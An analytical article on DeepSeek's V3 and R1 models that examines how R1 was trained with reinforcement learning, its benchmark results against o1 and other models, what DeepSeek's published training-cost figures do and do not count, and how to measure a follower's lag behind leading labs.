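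If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal Nature, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The method therefore needs a model that already guesses right some of the time. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question in at least one of its training runs. With that many attempts, a model that solves a problem 15% of the time has a 93% chance of getting it right at least once. If the model solves it only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it falls to less than 2%.

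DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning failed on smaller models. Models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters barely improved and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion. Size was not the only factor, since Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, did improve. It reached 22.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. A follower that wanted to repeat R1-Zero's success first needed a strong base model, which DeepSeek had in V3.

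### What R1-Zero could do

The AIME is a math competition for strong American high-school students. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 exams rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or from about 2 correct answers in 15 to nearly 12. The 77.9% figure comes from the current version of the R1 paper. The first version, from January 2025, gave 71.0%.

R1-Zero improved mostly on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition questions graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, it quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels. On the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps.

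DeepSeek presents these words as signs that the model had learned to reflect on its work. Kambhampati is sceptical because the reward depends only on the final answer. Every token in a response with a correct answer gets the same credit, including any dead ends, so the training gives no direct evidence that the visible steps produce the result.

He also points out that a model may have memorised the answers to a fixed test. The 2024 AIME problems were online before DeepSeek finished collecting V3's training text that July. DeepSeek deleted any passage that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or solution, but admits this misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is better evidence because it was held after R1's release. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15 on it, compared with 3.3 for V3. That is slightly below R1's rate on the 2024 papers, so memorisation can explain only a small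 part of the 2024 score.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and its final summary often gave only the answer. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model in four stages. The percentages below are scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest questions, where R1-Zero scored 17.1%.

1. **Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples (23.2%).** R1-Zero wrote most of the solutions. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, had V3 tidy them up, and used human annotators to set the style and check the results.
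2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems (30.4%).** The rewards were those of R1-Zero, plus one for keeping to a single language.
3. **Fine-tuning V3's base model afresh on about 800,000 examples (33.2%).** The model from stage 2 wrote some 600,000 of these, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The rest covered writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. **A second round of reinforcement learning (34.4%).** Programs still checked the reasoning problems, while neural networks scored answers to open-ended questions for helpfulness and harmlessness.

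The two models have quite different strengths:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, a Chinese school olympiad (%) | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| IFEval, following instructions (%) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests (% of comparisons won) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

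R1-Zero already matched or beat R1 at mathematics and science. The later stages, much of which were ordinary product development, improved the model's programming and made it usable for everyday requests. Reinforcement learning with simple rewards was therefore enough to reproduce the central result of o1, a very large gain on problems with checkable answers. R1 scored close to the full version of o1 on most tests.

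The final training runs took little of the 130 days. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips in about 198 hours, a little over eight days, and the runs for R1 took roughly another 80 hours. It had first tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using its older A100 chips.

### Passing the skill on

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It fine-tuned them on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, without any reinforcement learning. Their scores on AIME 2024 ranged from 28.9% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% for one with 32 billion. GPT-4o scored 9.3%, and o1-mini, the small reasoning model that OpenAI had released with the o1 preview, scored 63.6%. The smallest model beat GPT-4o on AIME but not on the GPQA science questions, where it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

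DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the same base model trained on R1's answers. A follower with access to a strong model's written reasoning can gain more by training a small model on it than by repeating the reinforcement learning. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which prevented followers from training on it, at least officially. If DeepSeek did train on outputs from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI later suggested, R1 was a less independent replication than it appears.

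DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples, and used an early R1 model to write the source material for those in mathematics, programming and logic. The early model's reasoning was accurate but its answers were too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained intermediate models to combine that reasoning with the style of ordinary answers, and selected the best of what they produced.

To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained V2.5, V3's predecessor, on the same kind of data. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 31.1% to 37.4%, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. V3's gain may have been larger or smaller, but some of its strength in mathematics and programming in December 2024 probably came from the reasoning work. DeepSeek must also have had a working reasoning model before it finished V3, weeks before it released R1.

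### Why several companies could do it at once

Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 came so soon because the method was so new. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with both OpenAI and DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay the week after R1's release to argue for stricter chip controls. His explanation of R1's timing does not depend on his case for those controls.

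Dario Amodei's essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" starts from scaling laws, the regular relationship between training compute and the quality of the resulting model. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. OpenAI's chart of o1's progress similarly shows accuracy rising smoothly as training compute multiplies.

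By this reasoning, a tenfold lead in spending costs little to close while budgets are small. Going from $100,000 to $1 million takes another $900,000, which any serious developer can find, while a similar gain from $100 million to $1 billion takes another $900 million. Amodei thought every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning in January 2025, so several could make good reasoning models if they started from a strong pre-trained model. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and predicted it would end quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

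Dario Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting, since it essentially replicated o1. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of his essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, pointed instead to R1-Zero, quoting the ARC-AGI benchmark's team, who considered it much more important than R1. The commenter asked whether the large laboratories had already known that reinforcement learning would work without human examples. If they had, R1-Zero was news only to outsiders; otherwise, DeepSeek had found something the leader could use too.

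The evidence from that winter fits Amodei's account well. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning cost about $294,000 at the GPU rental price it assumed, and used about 5% as many GPU-hours as training V3. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ, in November 2024, and Google released an experimental one in December. xAI and Anthropic followed in February 2025. DeepSeek was neither the first nor the last of the companies to follow OpenAI, at least five of which had released a reasoning model within six months of the o1 preview.

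Replications after January 2025 are weaker evidence than R1 itself of how fast a follower can work out a hidden method, because DeepSeek had published how it trained R1. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, began an open reproduction of R1 within days, and academic groups applied the method to small models.

Spending rose as Amodei expected. In April 2025 OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 that July showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training.

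DeepSeek could clearly have managed to spend twenty times as much on reinforcement learning as it did for R1, since the work would have occupied the 2,048 chips that trained V3 for about two months. A $100 million run, at $2 per GPU-hour, would need 50 million GPU-hours, which is almost three years' work for 2,048 chips but only six weeks' for 50,000. Whether DeepSeek could keep up with spending on that scale depends on which estimate of its chip stock is right and how many of those chips it could spare from serving users.

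Amodei did not say when the crossover point would end, so his prediction is hard to test. If he meant that a few hundred thousand dollars of reinforcement learning would soon stop being enough to match the leader, the growth in spending supports his prediction. If he meant that only a few American companies would be able to make strong reasoning models, he was wrong at least about the timing, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the frontier in July 2026, 18 months after R1. But K3 does not show that the method stayed cheap, because Moonshot may have spent far more on it than DeepSeek did.

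## What the training cost figures count

DeepSeek's published training costs for V3 and R1 total less than $6 million, while SemiAnalysis put the cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion. Both figures could be right, because the first covers only the computing for two final training runs, while the second covers all the machines that DeepSeek and its parent fund may have access to. Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget.

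The published figures fall under five kinds of cost:

| Kind of cost | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $5.576 million for V3 | DeepSeek |
| Final run | $294,000 for R1, on top of V3 | DeepSeek |
| Final run | "a few $10M's" for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2 to 4 times the compute of V3's final run | Interconnects |
| Staff | More than $10 million a year | Interconnects |
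| Chips owned | About $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million to operate them | SemiAnalysis |
| Chips owned | About $1 billion for 50,000 chips | Amodei |
| Serving users | $87,072 a day | DeepSeek |

These rows cannot be added together to get a total cost. DeepSeek priced its GPU-hours at an assumed rental rate, and rent already covers a share of a chip's purchase price and electricity. SemiAnalysis counted the purchase and running costs directly, so adding its figure to DeepSeek's would count the same chips twice.

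### V3's final run

DeepSeek lists three stages of computing in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The first row is the 180,000 GPU-hours it took to train on each trillion tokens, multiplied by the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used. In the second stage, DeepSeek trained the model to handle texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then up to 128,000.

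DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure multiplies the GPU-hours it measured by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. At $1 an hour the same run would cost $2.8 million, and at $4 it would cost $11.2 million. Buying the chips would cost far more. Lambert, in Interconnects, uses a market price of $30,000 for an H100, which puts 2,048 chips at about $61 million. Rented out continuously at $2 an hour, a chip would take about 21 months to cover its purchase price, ignoring electricity and networking. A newcomer with $5.6 million could therefore have repeated V3's final run only by renting 2,048 well-connected chips for two months, and only if it already knew exactly what to run.

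DeepSeek states in its report that the total excludes earlier research and experiments. Much of the public discussion omitted this qualification, and Lambert added a note to his article after a reader pointed out that DeepSeek had disclosed the exclusion.

The total also leaves out the cost of the early R1 model that wrote many of V3's fine-tuning examples, which is one reason the last stage looks so cheap. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model during the run. If that is accurate, failed attempts within the run added nothing to the cost.

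### Whether the hours are plausible

After R1 came out, some people accused DeepSeek of understating what it had spent. Epoch AI tested the claim by working out how much arithmetic V3 needed and asking whether the stated chips could have done it in the stated time:

1. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change.
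2. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and saw 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
3. The 2.664 million GPU-hours contain 9.6 billion seconds of chip time.
4. Each chip therefore did about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

An H800's theoretical peak is 1.5 to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, depending on the version, which gives the 17% to 23% of peak mentioned earlier. If DeepSeek had reported far too few GPU-hours, this percentage would have been impossibly high. A total of 500,000 GPU-hours, for instance, would have required its chips to run at more than 90% of peak for the whole run. Epoch AI found the reported hours high for a model of this design and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported them.

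It is harder to rule out that the reported hours are too low. If the run had taken three times as many, the chips would have operated at 6% to 8% of peak performance. That is possible, but it fits badly with the work DeepSeek's engineers did to keep the chips busy.

The check also depends on two inputs, one much more reliable than the other. Anyone can confirm the more reliable one, the model's size, because DeepSeek published the weights. Epoch AI did so from the model's configuration file. The model has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and each expert holds three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. Together, the experts hold 653 billion parameters, nearly all of the 671 billion that DeepSeek states.

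The number of tokens can't be checked from the published files, as Amodei points out in a footnote, although he accepts the $6 million at face value. DeepSeek didn't publish its training data, so it could have used 30 trillion tokens, and twice the compute, without the files showing it. The best evidence for the reported 14.8 trillion is circumstantial. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B, and Epoch AI considers DeepSeek's number normal for a model of V3's size. The weights also don't show whether DeepSeek discarded an earlier full-size training run.

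### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek's paper of January 2025 did not mention R1's compute. SemiAnalysis took the silence as deliberate, on the grounds that a figure would have shown DeepSeek to have more chips than its public story suggested. In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version, and the supplementary material contained the numbers that now appear in *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Stage | Chips and time | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
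|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | Not stated | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Press accounts got the details wrong. Reuters, in CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, left out the training of R1-Zero and gave 512 chips and 80 hours, which would cost only $82,000. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train* gives 648 chips, probably a misreading of "64*8", DeepSeek's way of writing 64 servers with eight chips each. The 101,000 GPU-hours in the table match 512 chips running for 198 hours, while 648 chips would make 128,000.

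A rough estimate suggests that these hours were more than enough. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. If each answer averaged 10,000 tokens, which is generous for answers that grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, the model wrote 53 billion tokens. DeepSeek says that one server generates about 14,800 tokens per second when serving users, according to The Decoder. At that rate, 64 servers would need about 16 hours to write them all. Training on the same tokens at V3's pre-training speed would take another 19 hours.

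The remaining 160 hours or so are plenty of time for the slow parts of reinforcement learning, such as waiting for long answers to finish and running programs to check each result. This calculation gives no reason to think that 512 chips were too few, though it does not prove the figure, because the number of steps also comes from DeepSeek.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that R1's training cost about $1 million. It had to guess how many answers the model generated per step, so it used 65,536, a figure from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that this guess was its biggest source of uncertainty. The true number was 512. The estimate was only about three times too high because Epoch AI also assumed that reinforcement learning kept the chips as busy as pre-training did, which lowered the estimate.

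The $294,000 for R1 has the same limits as V3's figure, and it also excludes the cost of training V3, which R1 was built on. Elizabeth Gibney notes in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that it comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. Adding it to V3's reported figure gives about $5.87 million for the final runs of both models. The $294,000 also omits the cost of trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped, and the people who checked the training examples. Reuters set the $294,000 beside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was describing the full cost of training, while the $294,000 covers only the last stage of training R1.

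### Experiments and staff

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much compute went into the experiments behind V3. In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that they used two to four times as much as the final run, or $11 million to $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. He bases this on the common practice of testing ideas in thousands of runs on small models, typically with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to limit the time spent on full-size runs that might fail. His team at Ai2, an American non-profit institute, fine-tuned about 1,000 models to produce Tülu 3, and only one of those runs would appear in a table like DeepSeek's.

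The estimate is reasonable, but it is based on what other developers do. It also covers only pre-training, and there is no agreed way to divide the cost of work used in several models. Latent attention took a team several months to develop, according to SemiAnalysis, and was used in V2, V3 and R1. Charging the whole cost to V2 would give V3 a lower total development cost than charging a third to each model.

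Staff costs are easier to bound. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and SemiAnalysis put the whole company at about 150 employees. Lambert's estimate of "over $10M per year" is about $70,000 a head, which looks low beside SemiAnalysis's report that DeepSeek allegedly offered some promising candidates more than $1.3 million. Even if all 150 employees had earned $1.3 million, the wage bill would have been under $200 million a year, and a few tens of millions is far more likely. Salaries probably cost DeepSeek several times as much as V3's final run, but much less than its chips.

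### SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chips

SemiAnalysis published its estimate on 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell. The German technology site heise online gives the breakdown:

| Nvidia chip | Number |
|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 |

The last three belong to the Hopper generation and make up the widely quoted figure of 50,000 chips, which some people misquoted as 50,000 H100s. Amodei made that mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay, and heise online suspects that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, made it too. SemiAnalysis estimated that servers for all 60,000 chips cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. It was more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

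SemiAnalysis says it believes the figure of 50,000 chips and refers readers to its own model of the chip market for details. Most of the other writers who gave the number were repeating this estimate, not confirming it independently. ChinaTalk's editors credited it to Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis. Lambert took the upper end of his range of 20,000 to 50,000 chips (in A100 equivalents) from Patel and the lower end from ChinaTalk. Amodei wrote that "we can't be certain it is true" and cited SemiAnalysis for the mix of chip types.

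The independent evidence conflicts. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, but Nvidia said DeepSeek had used H800s, not H100s. DeepSeek's account of serving its users mentions only H800s. That is a little surprising if it had 30,000 H20s, because SemiAnalysis considers the H20 better for that work, although some of those chips may still have been on order. SemiAnalysis had also expected the missing compute figure for R1 to reveal a large stock of chips, but DeepSeek reported using 512 chips for less than twelve days.

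Even if the estimate is right, $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3, because High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips and also use them for trading, research and serving users. Fifty thousand chips supply 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 0.6% of that. The chips matter because they let DeepSeek run the experiments that made a cheap final run possible.

Lambert estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million than $5.5 million, and that it could easily exceed $1 billion in the United States. Estimates of how this compares with American developers differ. Amodei called DeepSeek's total spending "not vastly different" from that of American AI laboratories, because he thought they had only two or three times as many chips. Lambert put the big American technology companies' spending on AI at close to $10 billion a year or more, about twenty times his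 estimate for DeepSeek. The two disagree partly because they compared DeepSeek with different companies, since Google and Meta also buy chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. By either comparison, DeepSeek was well funded, and it is wrong to describe it as a small team that beat richer rivals with $6 million.

### Serving users

In March 2025, DeepSeek published its cost of serving V3 and R1. The service used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, which comes to $87,072 a day at $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, 64 days of serving would cost as much as V3's final training run, and a full year would cost about $32 million. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek moved some of these servers to research and training at night, when demand fell.

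DeepSeek calculated a theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day, 545% more than the daily cost, according to The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential*. DeepSeek applied R1's prices to all usage, although the same servers also ran V3, whose output had cost about half as much before discounts. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower.

In January, Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both guessed that DeepSeek was selling its models for little more than they cost to run. But if its servers cost $2 per chip per hour, DeepSeek's list prices left a comfortable margin, and it charged so much less than OpenAI partly because OpenAI's margin was even larger. In any case, low prices are poor evidence of a low training cost, because training a model and running it are separate expenses.

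### Comparing like with like

The cleanest comparison for V3 is with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its GPU-hours and the two can be compared without guessing a price. Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, reports that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's $2 per hour, that would have cost $62 million, eleven times V3's total.

Stanford's AI Index estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million, which implies about $5.50 per GPU-hour. That total is about thirty times DeepSeek's $5.576 million for V3, but DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour, and the difference in prices accounts for a factor of almost three. At the AI Index's implied price, V3 would have cost about $15 million.

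Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, "cost a few $10M's to train", and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to make it. If "a few" means $20 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost between 3.6 and 9 times as much to train as V3. Like V3's figure, this one covers only the final run. SemiAnalysis remarked that Anthropic would hardly have raised billions of dollars if it needed only tens of millions.

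V3 therefore cost about one-eleventh as much to train as Llama and perhaps one-fifth as much as Sonnet. Both ratios are large, but far smaller than the ratio of billions to $6 million.

### Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend

A later model should be cheaper, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year. Amodei writes that developers constantly find algorithmic improvements that act as multipliers on compute. Most are about 1.2 times, some are about 2 times and a few are about 10 times. A 2-times improvement would cut the cost of a $10 million model to $5 million.

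A 2020 paper by Amodei's team estimated the combined effect at 1.68 times a year. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that it had reached about 4 times a year, including better hardware and more efficient use of it. SemiAnalysis cited estimates of 4 times a year. Epoch AI has published rates of about 3 and about 6 times a year for the fall in compute alone. Amodei also noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks 15 months later, at about a tenth of the price. That is a fall of 6.3 times a year, though prices reflect profit margins as well as costs.

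His argument that V3 was nothing out of the ordinary has two steps. First, at 4 times a year, a model as good as the American models developed a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. Second, V3 was not quite as good as those models. He put the shortfall at about 2 times "on the scaling curve", meaning that the older methods could have produced a model of V3's quality for half of what the American models cost. The two factors multiply:

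expected saving = (yearly rate)^(gap in years) × shortfall in quality = 4¹ × 2 = 8

V3 would therefore be on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as its American rivals. Amodei reckoned that the saving over Sonnet was smaller than this, and concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

He was generous to himself with the gap. His essay dates Sonnet's training to 9 to 12 months before late January 2025 and V3's to November and December 2024, and he describes the American models as 7 to 10 months older. The expected saving depends heavily on this and on the yearly rate:

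| Yearly rate | Gap of 7 months | Gap of 10 months | Gap of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 (the 2020 paper) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 (Epoch AI, lower) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 (Amodei) | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 6 (Epoch AI, higher) | 5.7 | 8.9 | 12.0 |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, it cost 5.4 times as much as V3. That ratio is within the range Amodei's rate gives for 7 to 10 months, slightly better than the trend at 3 times a year and slightly worse at 6. V3 was clearly ahead of the trend only at the 2020 rate, which nearly everyone thinks is out of date. Amodei's conclusion holds up, although "on trend" is a fairer description than "not even that".

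The factor of 2 for V3's shortfall against Sonnet is the weakest part of the calculation. Amodei introduced it with "let's say" and called it generous to DeepSeek. Without it, every number in the table halves, and V3 would have been well ahead of a 3-fold or 4-fold annual trend. So if V3 really equalled Sonnet, its cost was impressive. Epoch AI offers some support for the factor of 2. Its best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American laboratories by about six months in software efficiency, which amounts to a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 if efficiency improves 3-fold to 6-fold a year.

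Amodei also had reasons to play V3 down. He was arguing for export controls, and Anthropic's investors need to believe that its lead over competitors such as DeepSeek is worth paying for. Outsiders cannot check the cost of Sonnet, for which he declined to give an exact number, and the quality shortfall is his own judgement. However, the trend does not depend on his word. SemiAnalysis, which sells research and not models, also thought V3's low cost was what one should expect after several months of progress.

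V3's saving over Llama was much larger than the trend predicts. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five months before V3. Even if costs fall by a factor of 6 a year, the trend predicts a saving of only about 2 times over that period for a model of equal quality. V3's saving was 11 times, and it scored better. The trend describes developers at the frontier, whose designs were much more efficient than Llama's. This helps explain why V3 astonished people who knew training costs mainly from Meta's publications, while Amodei, who knew what Anthropic had spent, called it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve".

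If he is right, much of a follower's saving comes from training later. If the cost of a given quality falls by a factor of 4 each year, a developer that trains its model 7 months after the leader pays about 45% of the leader's final-run cost for the same quality, and one that waits 10 months pays about 31%. The follower also has to know how to use the better methods. Lambert thought other developers could take the $5.5 million at face value only if DeepSeek had also released its training data and code. Without them, he expected it to take a few years before anyone could train a model as good as V3 for that sum.

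## How far behind V3 and R1 were

Estimates of DeepSeek's lag in early 2025 ran from a few weeks to ten months. Much of the spread comes from people comparing different models and using different dates.

### Four ways to measure a lag

- Matching lag: the time between the leader's first published model with a given score and the follower's first published model with that score.
- Same-day gap: the difference in score between the follower's new model and the best model anyone had published by that day. It becomes a number of months only when the follower later reaches the higher score.
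- Training lag: the time between the dates when the two developers trained models of equal quality.
- Hidden gap: the difference in score between the follower's new model and the best one the leader has built but not released.

Suppose a leader finishes a model that scores 60 in January and releases it in April. In June it finishes one that scores 75 and holds it back for testing until September. A follower finishes a model that scores 60 in July and releases it in August. The matching lag is four months (April to August) and the training lag is six (January to July). The same-day gap is zero, because the leader's best released model in August also scores 60, but the hidden gap, which counts the leader's unreleased model, is 15 points.

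It takes at least two measurements, made in the same way at different dates, to tell fast following from catching up. A fast follower keeps a short, steady lag, while a developer that is catching up has a lag that shrinks towards zero. The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays steady. If the length of the longest task a leader's model can do doubles every six months, a follower six months behind can do 30-minute tasks when the leader can do one-hour tasks. A year later, the follower can do two-hour tasks and the leader can do four-hour tasks.

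### The dates for V3 and R1

The table uses AIME and SWE-bench Verified, in which the model has to fix 500 real bugs reported in open-source software.

| Measure | V3, 26 December 2024 | R1, 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lag | 7 months after GPT-4o, 6 after the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 months after o1-preview, 5 to 7 weeks after the full o1 |
| Same-day gap | 40 points behind o1 on AIME, 9 behind the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | Level with o1 on AIME, 2 points behind Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified |
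| Training lag | 7 to 10 months, by Amodei's estimate | At least 2 months |
| Hidden gap | At least 30 points on SWE-bench Verified | At least 22 points on SWE-bench Verified |

R1's lag can be measured from either o1-preview or o1, because its performance fell between theirs. DeepSeek released R1, its answer to OpenAI's new kind of model, four months after o1-preview. But o1-preview had scored far lower than R1 on AIME, so the first published model at R1's level in mathematics was the full o1, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 5 December and to developers on 17 December.

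For V3, the training lag is longer than the matching lag. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic trained Sonnet two to five months before releasing it in June 2024, while DeepSeek released V3 within weeks of training it. Release dates therefore understate the lead of a company that tests its models for longer before selling them. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so it can hardly have begun R1's main training before November, two months after OpenAI had finished o1-preview. The training lag for R1 could be much longer than that, because OpenAI has not said when it trained o1.

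The hidden gap is the least certain of the four. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported that it solved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified, but did not release it until the following April. DeepSeek reported 42.0% for V3 and 49.2% for R1, though the companies ran the test differently. Nobody outside Anthropic and Google knows what unreleased models those companies had that winter. Amodei wrote only that developers sometimes train larger models that are "not yet ready". DeepSeek also had unreleased work, including an early version of R1.

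### V3 on DeepSeek's own tests

The matching lags in the table are valid only if V3 equalled GPT-4o and Sonnet. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares the three on 22 tests, nine of which appear here. Scores are percentages, except in the Codeforces row, which gives the share of human competitors the model would beat.

| Test | V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
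| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 51.6 | 20.3 | 23.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 49.6 | 45.3 | 16.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge | 75.9 | 78.0 | 72.6 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
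| Chinese SimpleQA | 64.8 | 51.3 | 59.3 |

V3 beat both American models on 15 of the 22 tests, including all three in mathematics, all three in Chinese, and nine of the other 16. Its best results were in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek had trained it on the early R1 model's solutions. Its worst was on a test of factual questions in English. DeepSeek attributes this to having devoted more of V3's training text to Chinese, which fits its win on the Chinese version of the same test.

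How far behind DeepSeek was depends on the benchmark. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and V3, released seven months later, scored 13 points lower. On AIME, V3 beat every ordinary chat model in the comparison and trailed only reasoning models such as o1-preview, which had been out for three months. An average lag across benchmarks like these would depend more on the mix of tests than on DeepSeek.

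DeepSeek ran the American models itself through their developers' paid services and limited every model to 8,192 tokens per answer. It used the October 2024 version of Sonnet, the strongest then on sale, but the oldest version of GPT-4o. It clearly had access to a later GPT-4o, because the same report includes the August version in a comparison of how well models judge each other's answers.

### R1 against o1

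DeepSeek could not easily reach o1 from mainland China, so in *DeepSeek-R1* it copied o1's scores from OpenAI's own publications. Ten of its tests have a score for both models:

| Test | o1 | R1 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, recent contest problems (%) | 63.4 | 65.9 | +2.5 |
| DROP, reading (part marks, out of 100) | 90.2 | 92.2 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 96.4 | 97.3 | +0.9 |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 79.2 | 79.8 | +0.6 |
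| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 48.9 | 49.2 | +0.3 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge (%) | 91.8 | 90.8 | −1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.7 | 71.5 | −4.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 61.7 | 53.3 | −8.4 |
| SimpleQA (%) | 47.0 | 30.1 | −16.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 | −32 |

R1 and o1 each score higher on five of the tests in the table. R1's leads are all small, while three of o1's are larger. Leads of one or two points mean little because two companies ran the tests, each under its own settings. The table supports the claim that R1 had caught o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but gives much less support to the broader claim that R1 was o1's equal. R1 also did not beat the October Sonnet at fixing bugs, although Sonnet was three months older and not a reasoning model.

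### METR's timed tasks

METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It had no connection with DeepSeek and ran V3 and R1 on another company's servers.

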